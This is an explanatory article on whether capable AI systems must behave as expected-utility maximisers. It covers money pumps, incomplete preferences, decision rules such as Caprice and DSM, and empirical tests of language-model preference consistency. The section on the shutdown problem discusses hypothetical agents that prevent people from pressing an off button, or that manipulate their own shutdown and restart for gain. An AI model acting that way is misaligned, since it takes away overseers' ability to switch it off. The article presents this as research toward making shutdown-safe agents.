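Most of modern probability theory rules out such a lottery by requiring *countable additivity*, which means that the probabilities of a sequence of separate events, even an infinite one, add up to the probability that one of them happens. Here the zeros would add up to 0, but the probability that some number comes up is 1. Savage didn't impose this requirement. Liu explains in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism* that Savage wanted every set of states to count as an event, and that the standard measure of length on a line has no countably additive extension to all sets of points. The problem disappears, as Li accepts, if probabilities are countably additive and only some sets of states count as events.

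*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper that analyses the same kind of construction, lists several other ways to avoid dominated choices, including limiting the available options or outcomes and adding dominance as an axiom. The paper concludes that anyone who appeals to an ideal theory of choice should say which principle guarantees dominance. For infinite sets of states too large to list in a sequence, the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility.

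The practical consequences look small. The agent is indifferent between the tickets, and Li says that the result is not itself a money pump. Peter Wakker showed in 1993 that dominance still holds when every option has only finitely many possible outcomes. An improvement can then take only finitely many sizes, and at least one of them must have positive probability, which raises the expected utility. A machine with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so this failure shouldn't affect it. For the coherence argument, the result means that even a perfect expected-utility maximiser may need an extra principle to rule out dominated choices.

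### Would a capable agent remove every inconsistency?

The case for the second premise is that developers put enormous effort into making AI systems competent. Engineers fix faults, customers abandon worse products, and AI systems increasingly help to train other AI systems. If following dominated strategies makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove the tendency to follow them.

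Companies are under heavy pressure too, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Even if every member ranks the options consistently, the majority's preferences can form a cycle, as the courier's did when she counted criteria for the three vans. Such companies still survive, but the comparison is suggestive at best, because most of their competitors have boards that vote the same way, and a rival without the flaw might do better.

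Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. People violate the conditions of expected utility in many ways, while many other animals come fairly close to satisfying them. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has to keep its preferences consistent across 45 pairs, and one that distinguishes 1,000 options has to do so across 499,500.

It's also unclear how much an agent gains by becoming immune to money pumps. To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone has to know about it, want to profit from it and have the right goods to trade. If the cycle is over rare minerals, for example, only someone who has those minerals can exploit it. And when people exploit one another, they mostly use lies, threats, economic power or better information, all of which can work on someone whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

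A dominated strategy can waste resources even without an exploiter, though. The traveller in Omohundro's example wastes her time even if the taxi drivers don't know her preferences, and Yudkowsky points out that the penny in his pizza example can stand for time that nobody else gains. This is the better argument for the second premise, because a capable system that keeps undoing its own work will get less done whether or not anyone tries to exploit it.

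How hard an agent will try to stop losing money to a cycle in its preferences depends on how much time and computing consistency requires. An agent that describes the world with 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to evaluate one by one. It could use 20 facts instead and have about a million states, but it would then miss distinctions that might matter. Looking for inconsistencies also takes time that the agent could spend learning about, say, the stock market, which might protect it from bigger losses. If a cycle costs the agent $60 a year and finding it would take $1,000 of computing, it is sensible to leave the cycle alone.

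An inconsistent agent might also have reason not to give its successor consistent preferences. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a replacement. To make the replacement's preferences consistent, it has to drop or reverse at least one of the three. If the replacement prefers A to C, it will use resources to get A even when C is available, and the original system would consider A the worse result.

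Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He replies that if an inconsistency is too subtle for a very capable machine to find, it may be too subtle for us as well, so expected utility could still be our best description of the machine. This reply covers only inconsistencies that the machine has tried and failed to remove, not those that it could easily find but has no reason to fix.

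These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that pressure to be competent should push AI systems towards approximate consistency, most strongly in situations they meet often and where inconsistency causes large losses. A system that buys and sells all day should be hard to lead through a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money. Its preferences about situations it rarely meets could stay inconsistent for a long time.

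## Whether an agent with gaps in its preferences must lose

Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions of expected utility assume that an agent has no preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The coherence argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that gaps lead to losses.

### Two series of trades

Suppose a collector has this gap. She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but she can't compare either with the album. Two series of trades might leave her worse off than she needed to be:

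- **Souring:** She starts with the egg and a dollar (A) and can swap them for the album (B). If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg alone (A−).
- **Sweetening:** She starts with the egg alone (A) and can swap it for the album (B). If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg and a dollar (A+).

Accepting both trades in the souring series is a dominated strategy, because she could have kept the dollar by refusing to trade. So is refusing the first trade in the sweetening series, because two swaps would have earned her a dollar. If she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she ends up with the egg alone a quarter of the time in the souring series and half the time in the sweetening series.

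The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring series in 1997. The collector can refuse either trade without acting against any preference, unlike the professor with circular preferences, who preferred each step towards her loss. Decision theorists call a money pump *forcing* if the agent's preferences compel every step, and *non-forcing* if they merely allow it. Both of the collector's series are non-forcing, so whether she loses depends on how she chooses when she has no preference.

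### Rules for choosing across a gap

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defended the rule that an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Under this rule, the collector keeps her egg and dollar in the souring series. But she refuses the album in the sweetening series, so she never gets the chance to gain a dollar.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the souring series, the collector may keep the egg and dollar or swap them for the album. If she swaps, she won't then accept the egg alone.

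Thornley argues that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can predict its later choices and take them into account now.

Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. The proof is by contradiction:

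1. The agent moves on only if it considers at least one of B and C no worse than A. If it considered both worse, it would foresee this and take A.
2. Suppose the rule then makes the agent act against a preference. For example, it rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, which leaves only C, although the agent prefers B to C.
3. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.
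4. Both B and C are then worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works for longer series. If an agent prefers one option to another and has turned down something better than the first, it has also turned down something better than the second. So anything it prefers to a permitted option is also permitted.

If the collector doesn't know the second offer is coming, the rule might leave her with no good choice. But her loss would be due to missing information, so it would not show that anything is wrong with her preferences.

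Following the rule requires memory. The collector must refuse to trade the album for the egg alone if she gave up the egg and dollar earlier, but otherwise she may accept. Gustafsson's money pumps assume that an agent considers only what it can still get, which would rule out following the rule. This objection has little force against a prediction about machines, because an engineer can easily make a program record the options it has turned down. The collector also has an easier task than a resolute agent with circular preferences, which has to refuse trades it wants to stick to its plan.

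As worded, Thornley's rule doesn't solve the sweetening series, because the collector hasn't turned anything down when she decides whether to keep the egg. In a reply to Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley gave a broader rule that he called Caprice, after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. It represents the agent by several utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The Caprice rule is:

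> The agent rejects a series of trades if another available series has a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the series that remain.

The collector's preferences fit these two utility functions:

| | Album | Egg alone | Egg and a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Second utility function | 20 | 10 | 11 |

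The egg with a dollar scores higher than the egg alone on both functions, so Caprice rules out ending with the egg alone in either series. It lets her end with either the album or the egg and a dollar, since each scores higher than the other on one function.

### A formal guarantee

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley holds that rationality doesn't require complete or transitive preferences, only Suzumura consistency, which means that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

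Bradley's own rule, strong maximality, first eliminates every option the agent considers worse than another, then any option the agent considers equal to an eliminated one. Suppose a buyer prefers a red van to a blue one, considers the blue and green vans equally good, and can't compare red with green. Ordinary maximality allows her to choose green because she prefers neither of the other vans to it. Strong maximality eliminates green because she considers it only as good as blue, which she considers worse than red.

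DSM applies this idea to plans. At each choice, the agent keeps the plans that are acceptable by strong maximality and picks any of them that was not strictly worse than another plan earlier. The earlier comparison only narrows the set of plans that are still acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its current preferences. In the souring series, DSM stops the collector from swapping the album for the egg alone, because keeping the egg and dollar was a better plan at the start.

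Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences, he proves that:

- If an agent knows where every choice leads and chooses a new plan by DSM at each step, it always ends with a strongly maximal outcome.
- If chance events also occur, its earlier and later judgements about which plans are acceptable still agree, provided the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
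- If the agent works backwards from the end of the series using DSM, it no longer needs that condition on the probabilities.

Working backwards with strong maximality alone isn't enough, since it can still lead the agent to pass up a sure gain.

The result shows that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead it to follow dominated strategies, but it doesn't show that capable AI systems will have such gaps. An agent with complete preferences can avoid the same losses by maximising its utility. A developer who wants only a competent agent therefore has no reason to choose the more complicated design with gaps.

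### The case for committing in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences does better if it or its designer commits it in advance to preferences that a utility function can represent. Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but he changed his mind.

They imagine choosing a pizza together. They start with cheese and receive several offers to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one. Each can veto a swap, so the pair accepts only if both prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are:

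| Pizza | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, Wentworth and Lorell prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to give up two vetoes. Wentworth would allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Each swap makes the person who allows it worse off, but both gain if the overall effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni.

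Whether they both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose half their evenings start with mushroom and half with anchovy, and they get at most one offer each evening. They have a 20 per cent chance of being offered anchovy when they start with mushroom, and a 60 per cent chance of being offered pepperoni when they start with anchovy.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's average | Wentworth's average |
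|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Wentworth gives up his; Lorell has a one-in-three chance of giving up his | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Lorell would reject the agreement in the second row because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. The agreement in the last row avoids this problem by including a lottery when they sign, in which Lorell has a one-in-three chance of losing his veto. On average, anchovy then replaces mushroom on 10 per cent of evenings, and pepperoni replaces anchovy on another 10 per cent. The net effect is that they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom on 10 per cent of evenings, and each of them gains 0.1.

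A utility function can then represent the pair's choices, whatever the result of the lottery. If Lorell loses his veto, they rank the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy can tie for second.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar lottery helps whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If a finite set of options contains no such trio, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences by treating any remaining gaps as ties. They conclude that an agent will keep committing itself until it acts as a utility maximiser.

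They describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. It assumes, for instance, that both people expect the same offers. A reply to their post points out that it also depends on trades being repeated and reversible. For example, two people are unlikely to agree to a lottery over which of them dies.

Thornley blames the veto rule for the losses. The pair look ahead when they sign the agreement, but when they trade, they consider only the pizza on offer. If they also looked ahead while trading, they could follow Caprice and avoid dominated strategies without an agreement. If they never looked ahead, they wouldn't know they had missed a better pizza, so they would have no reason to change their preferences.

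Wentworth replied that looking ahead isn't enough if an agent doesn't know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a gamble. Suppose the collector can swap her egg for the album and, with probability q, is then offered the egg and a dollar in return for the album, which she would accept. On her first utility function, taking the album is worth 11q, compared with 10 for keeping the egg. On her second, it is worth 20 − 9q, which is more than 10 for any q. If q is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, taking the album is better on both functions and Caprice requires it. If q is lower, keeping the egg is better on the first function, so keeping it isn't a dominated strategy.

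The remaining case is a designer who can look ahead but builds an agent that can't. Training might take the designer's place if it favours agents that get better results. Thornley accepts that completing such an agent's preferences can sometimes help, but gives a case in which it doesn't.

Suppose the agent will face one of two series of trades, each with probability 0.5, and has to start by choosing between A and B. In one series, choosing B would give it the chance to get an improved A, so it makes a mistake if it chooses A. In the other, choosing A would give it the chance to get an improved B, so it makes a mistake if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of following a dominated strategy is

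0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The designer can change p by committing the agent to A or B, but the chance of a mistake stays the same. If the probabilities of the two series were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, committing the agent to B would reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4. But the agent would then never end up with A or the improved B. The designer might not consider this commitment better, because the agent has preference gaps between the A options and the B options. To reduce the chance further, the designer would have to let the agent look ahead.

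Wentworth points out that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers its incomplete preferences to the completed ones. He suspects the examples work because they leave out most of the trades a real agent might face. The examples show that committing in advance is not always an improvement, but they give an agent no reason to keep its gaps. Thornley wants gaps because they might make AI systems safer for the people who use them.

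### Do the gaps disappear over time?

An agent that follows one of these rules might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. If the collector gives up the egg and dollar for the album, she will then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, so she now seems to prefer the album. Thornley accepts that Caprice has this effect, but says an agent would have to face a wide range of choices before all its gaps disappeared, which might take a very long time or never happen.

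Petersen calls this worry *trammelling* and distinguishes what an agent chooses from what its preferences allow. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict it will eat, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along, because its preferences also allowed it to choose the water at the start.

He also considers agents that don't realise that more choices are coming. In series without chance events, if the later choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about, its choice among the acceptable options stays arbitrary. If new outcomes appear, some gaps can close, but not all of them. Suppose the agent can compare eggs that come with different amounts of money, and do the same for albums and violins, but can't compare one type of item with another. It may learn to reject the worse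 options of each type, but its choice among the best egg, the best album and the best violin remains arbitrary.

Wentworth objects that this doesn't address the practical problem. An agent that follows DSM picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour this plan. The gaps in its preferences no longer affect what it does, even if it could have picked another plan.

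A geometric result about weighted sums supports this objection. If an agent can randomise between finitely many policies and avoids any policy that scores worse on average than an available alternative on every one of its utility functions, then the policy it chooses maximises some weighted sum of those functions. An observer who saw only that policy could therefore describe the agent as an ordinary utility maximiser. The observer could tell the two apart only if the agent chose a policy several times and no single set of weights fitted all its choices.

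Petersen's argument still answers the money pump argument, which concerns only whether gaps lead to losses. Wentworth's objection matters if a designer needs the agent to keep acting on its gaps after it has chosen a plan.

### Gaps and gambles

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle about incomplete preferences and risk. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will contain the egg and which the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The collector can take either box but doesn't know how the coin landed.

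| Coin | Left box | Right box | Her preference if she knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Egg and a dollar | Album | None |
| Tails | Album and a dollar | Egg | None |

The left box seems better because it offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus an extra dollar. But she knows that if she could see inside, she would have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should prefer the left box because it gives her the same chances of getting outcomes she prefers. They reject the principle that she need not prefer a gamble if the alternative is certain not to turn out worse.

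Caprice gives the same answer if the collector uses average utilities. Adding a dollar to the album raises its utility to 1 on the first function and 21 on the second. The left box then averages 6 to the right box's 5 on the first function, and 16 to 15 on the second.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) identifies a conflict that is harder to resolve, involving a principle Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The principle allows the collector to prefer the left box, because she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

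Suppose a shopper prefers having more apples and more oranges but has no exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping her fruit and trading 2 oranges for 4 apples, or between keeping it and trading 2 apples for 4 oranges. A coin toss between these two trades would give her an average gain of one apple and one orange, which she would prefer to no change. But under Negative Dominance, she can't prefer the coin toss to keeping her fruit, because she doesn't prefer either of its results to keeping her fruit.

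The courier faces the same conflict when she compares taking Middle with tossing a coin to decide between Fast and Safe. The toss has higher average speed and safety than Middle. But if she prefers one route to another only when it dominates, she prefers neither Fast nor Safe to Middle, so under Negative Dominance she can't prefer the toss.

The shopper could reject the idea that only averages matter. Lederman shows that she would still face a conflict if she satisfied Independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. The proof also assumes that she considers a gamble on one fruit as good as its average when the number of the other fruit is fixed. Write (4, −2) for gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges:

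1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as no change. So is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, a gamble that gives each of these four results with equal probability is also as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both replacements are improvements, so by Independence the new gamble is better than no change.
4. Two results of the new gamble, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), include 4 extra oranges, and an even chance of these is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), include 4 extra apples, and an even chance of these is as good as (4, −2).
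5. By Independence, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is therefore better than no change. Since she prefers neither result to no change, this violates Negative Dominance.

The conflict remains if a large enough gain in one fruit can make up for a loss of the other, as long as some trades in each direction are still incomparable with making no trade. It also remains if the shopper is cautious about gambles on a single fruit. Lederman rejects Independence and proves that a theory with gaps and Negative Dominance can be consistent without it. An agent that compares average scores on several utility functions keeps Independence and has to give up Negative Dominance.

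Neither choice guarantees a loss. If the shopper pays a penny for the coin toss, she ends up with something she considers neither better nor worse than her original fruit.

If she refuses the coin toss every time, though, she could miss out on a likely gain. Accepting 100 such tosses would give her a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges than she started with. Negative Dominance doesn't require her to refuse the whole series, because many of its results are better than no change. She can avoid missing the gain by judging the series as a single plan, just as the collector avoids losing her dollar by planning ahead.

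### Gaps and shutdown

Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem gives designers a reason to want agents with gaps in their preferences. The problem is to build a useful AI system that won't resist being switched off. A system that prefers finishing its task to being switched off has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button, while one that prefers being switched off has a reason to press the button itself.

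Thornley suggests giving the agent preferences between ways of running for the same length of time, but not between being switched off at different times. For example, an agent that collects coins should prefer 2 coins to 1 if it runs until noon either way, but have no preference between running until noon and running until midnight, however many coins it collects in each case.

No agent with complete preferences can meet this requirement. It would have to be indifferent between collecting 1 coin by noon and 1 by midnight, and also between 1 by midnight and 2 by noon. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between collecting 1 coin by noon and 2 by noon, which defeats the purpose of building it.

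Thornley hopes that an agent with these gaps would not use resources to change when it shuts down. The gaps alone don't guarantee this, because an agent with no preference might still choose at random to interfere with the button. Thornley therefore adds principles for choice under uncertainty. One roughly requires that the agent not mind changes in the probabilities of different shutdown times.

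Wentworth thinks DSM could undermine the proposal, because the agent might start by choosing a plan in which someone presses the button and then make sure that happens, or choose one in which no one does and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe to switch off, but replies that the rest of Thornley's proposal restricts how the agent picks among them. At the time, he hadn't formally worked out how an agent following both DSM and Thornley's principles would behave.

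Another commenter on Petersen's post raised a problem that resembles the sweetening series. Suppose an agent could get a better result by letting someone switch it off and arranging to be restarted later. If it refuses because it can't compare being on with being off, it misses a sure gain. If it accepts, it is manipulating its own shutdown to get what it wants. Petersen answered that the shutdown case has requirements that this example leaves out. The example still shows why avoiding every dominated strategy could conflict with leaving the shutdown button alone.

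An agent might also have no reason to keep its gaps. If it prefers one option to another, it has a reason to avoid any change that would make it choose the worse one. But if it has a gap between them, it finds either choice acceptable, so it has no such reason to avoid acquiring a preference. Thornley acknowledges that this remains a problem. He has suggested training an agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, but wouldn't want to rely on that.

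## How consistently present AI systems choose

Researchers can test predictions about how capable agents will choose by observing real AI systems. Most of these tests use large language models, programs that learn from text and answer in words. A researcher asks a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, often thousands of times, and checks whether a single ranking of the outcomes could explain its answers.

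### Three ways to measure consistency

The simplest way to measure consistency is to count cycles. The researcher picks three outcomes at random, has the model choose between each pair, and records whether the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three choices can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would never produce one, so a low rate shows that the choices follow an order but not that the model cares about anything.

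Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A second method allows for this by giving each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The *Thurstonian* model then predicts that the AI will choose x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the probability is about 76 per cent. The researcher estimates the utilities from some of the choices and checks how well they predict the rest.

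A third method comes from economics and uses budgets. Suppose a shopper buys fruit on two days:

| Day | Apple price | Orange price | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more fruit, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. Her choice on Tuesday implies the opposite. Swapping the baskets would have got her the same 6 apples and 6 oranges for $16 instead of $20, so if only total fruit and money matter, she followed a dominated strategy. But if she had guests on Monday who wanted oranges, she may have made no mistake.

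The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them. He also proposed the *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how badly choices violate GARP. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) gives the formula. We count a basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the conflicts disappear. Here each rejected basket costs 80 per cent of what she spent, so the index is 0.8.

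*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that an index of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency. Suppose the shopper spends $11 on Tuesday on 4 apples and 3 oranges, which would have cost exactly $10 on Monday. Her choices still conflict, but the conflict disappears if e is even slightly below 1, so the index is 1. Passing the test also doesn't require much thought. A program that always spends half its money on each fruit gets a perfect score, because that split maximizes some utility function.

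*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the index to a language model's budget choices, and *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to moral survey answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Some of this variation may come from models answering in different roles, so *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing a role and testing consistency within it.

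### Do larger models choose more consistently?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

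For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed cycles. Utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and those models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results support the prediction of approximate consistency, but a cycle rate just under 1 per cent could still mean up to 207,000 cycles, because there are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500. The test also presented each pair separately. In a real series of trades, a model could have a record of what it had already given up and might choose differently.

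*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the basic finding held. Across four subjects, the utilities predicted on average 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and never less than 88.9 per cent. The figure was 93.6 per cent for the small Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so size made little difference here. But the paper also reports that these preferences failed to work as incentives for the models' behaviour. This matters because the coherence argument is about what agents do, not what they say they prefer.

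One result in *Utility Engineering* is evidence against consistency. When models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, larger models' choices fitted *hyperbolic* discounting better than the constant discount factor of standard reinforcement learning. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a payment in t months is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.05t. An agent that discounts this way would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, which is worth only $937.50 to it. But if both payments were two years further away, they would be worth about $455 and $536, so the agent would choose the $1,500.

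Two years later, it would want the $1,000 again. If it paid a small fee each time it changed its mind, it would end up with the $1,000 it could have had without paying. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so they did not observe such a reversal. An agent that doubts it will be paid could also discount like this without reversing its choice, because a promise that still stands after two years has become more credible.

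### Changing the question

GPT-4o sometimes chose by position. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick something. They therefore average the answers from the two orders and record a 50–50 choice, which makes the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

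Their reading is plausible, but the model could have a preferential gap instead. The small-improvement test could distinguish the two, but it would need an offer of about $3,001, not a jump to $10,000. *Utility Engineering* treats more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but when a question allows only "A" or "B", the model's answer can't show that it is unable to compare the options.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of their questions, and placed them in long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. Other changes had larger effects, especially on the paper's most widely discussed result, the rates at which GPT-4o would exchange lives in different countries. The paper estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reworded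 the questions found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in both models.

Results also depend on whether a model can decline to take sides. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models are stable or result from the survey's design. They found that rating scales with and without a neutral option could produce very different results. Letting models reason before they answer also seems to help. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika says it brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, the rate at which a model values the lives equally.

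A single prompt can mislead in studies of moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several, but did not describe it, and asked "Should I pull the lever?" When the researcher removed these and other possible distortions, all four models almost always chose to save the larger number of people.

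Giving different answers to the two versions is not necessarily a mistake, since someone might think that pulling the lever is right and still refuse to advise a stranger to do it. Changing an answer because the same two options appear in a different order is harder to justify, unless the agent has no preference between them. High consistency within one form of question therefore shows that a ranking fits those answers, but showing that the model itself has that ranking requires consistency across several forms.

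### Shopping lists and decoys

A good choice is easier to define in shopping tests because products have prices and ratings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes a small experiment in which six models each chose among three products in 800 trials. The table shows how much each feature changed, in percentage points, the chance that a model chose a product. A nudge is a cue meant to influence the buyer without changing the product.

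| Model | Best rating | Lowest price | Top of the list | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +98.0 | +42.4 | −31.7 | +4.9 |
| GPT-5 | +90.9 | +54.2 | −30.8 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +79.3 | +50.7 | −37.4 | +12.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +76.4 | +56.6 | −28.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +74.3 | +54.9 | −20.9 | +24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +73.9 | +42.9 | −16.1 | +25.1 |

The models mostly chose what a shopper would want, but they also tended to avoid the first product in the list. An objective that depends only on price and quality gives no reason to do that, though a shopper who suspects that sellers pay for the top place might have one. Avoiding the first product is harmless when the products are equally good, and these averages don't show how often a model rejected a product that was both the cheapest and the highest rated. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

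A decoy such as Detour can draw people towards the option that dominates it, which is the attraction effect.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a related effect in Jev, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list. Jev had to match requests, such as questions to a bank, with the right label. The researchers added one extra label to each list and compared Jev's top choice with and without it:

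| Added label | Top choice changed, all requests | Top choice changed, contested requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, random or similar | 5–6% | 14–16% |
| Near-copy of an existing label | 15% | 31% |

A label similar to a wrong answer reduced that answer's probability, the opposite of the attraction effect, and so moved the odds towards the correct answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 85.5 per cent to between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent.

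Whether such a change is a mistake depends on how the employer scores the answers. Suppose Jev gives label A a probability of 40 per cent and label B 60 per cent, and someone adds a copy of B. If only one of the copies counts as correct and Jev can't tell which, each has a 30 per cent chance, so A is the best choice. If either copy counts, B is still better. The test also can't show whether language models choose dominated options, because it covers only one model and its added labels were similar to other labels, not worse on every criterion.

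### Systematic and random mistakes

Even with an agreed objective, it matters whether an agent keeps making the same mistake or makes a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model on the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance measures how much its results differ from one run to the next. In software tasks, the target is to pass every test of the finished code. If there are ten tests, a model that fails the same two in every run has an error of 0.2, all of it from bias. A model that fails two at random each time also has an error of 0.2, but its average result on each test is 0.8, so bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the other 0.16 is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error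 that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 80 per cent for the second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more random.

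The effect of size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

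The random share of a model's error can rise while the model behaves less randomly overall. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and variance, the random part, falls from 0.10 to 0.03, the random share rises from 25 to 50 per cent even though variance has fallen by more than two thirds. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That goes further than the evidence, because a rare systematic error could still do the most harm.

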